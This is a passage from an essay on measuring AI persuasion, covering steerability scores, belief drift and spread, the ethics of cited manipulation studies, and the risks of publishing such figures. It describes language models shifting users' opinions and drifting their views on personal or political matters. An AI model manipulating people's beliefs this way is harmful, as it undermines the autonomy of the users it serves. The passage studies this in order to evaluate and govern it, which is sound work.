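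Measuring steerability also means pushing some participants towards the worse option. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* avoided much of this problem by inventing the supplements and funds, so that nobody could buy them, and by explaining the deception afterwards. But people have no attachment to an invented supplement, so a model that can change their minds about one might not be able to change their minds about abortion or their marriage. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 233 people on more personal decisions, including how to resolve a conflict. Tests that are closer to people's real lives give more useful results, but they also make it harder to justify steering anyone towards the worse option.

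Publishing the figures also has risks. A propagandist might use a high steering score to choose a model, although he could also find one by trying a few. A company could advertise that nobody can steer its assistant and say little about where the assistant drifts. Somebody also has to decide whether a drift is bad. If a model makes people more left-wing by giving them accurate information about poverty, some readers will call that education and others bias. Carroll and colleagues warn that even choosing a baseline for measuring change involves such judgements.

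These problems concern how to use the figures, though, and combining the figures into one score would only make the problems harder to see. Separate reporting is the best of the three options for evaluations in general, but a threshold is still useful for the narrower question of misuse.

A developer would then need rules for what to do about each figure. A high steering score is a reason to restrict who can instruct the model on elections or medicine. A harmful drift is a reason to repair the model for all users, since restricting instructions wouldn't help. If only the spread has grown, as with model C, the developer should find out which people the model is influencing and why before concluding from an average of zero that it had no effect.
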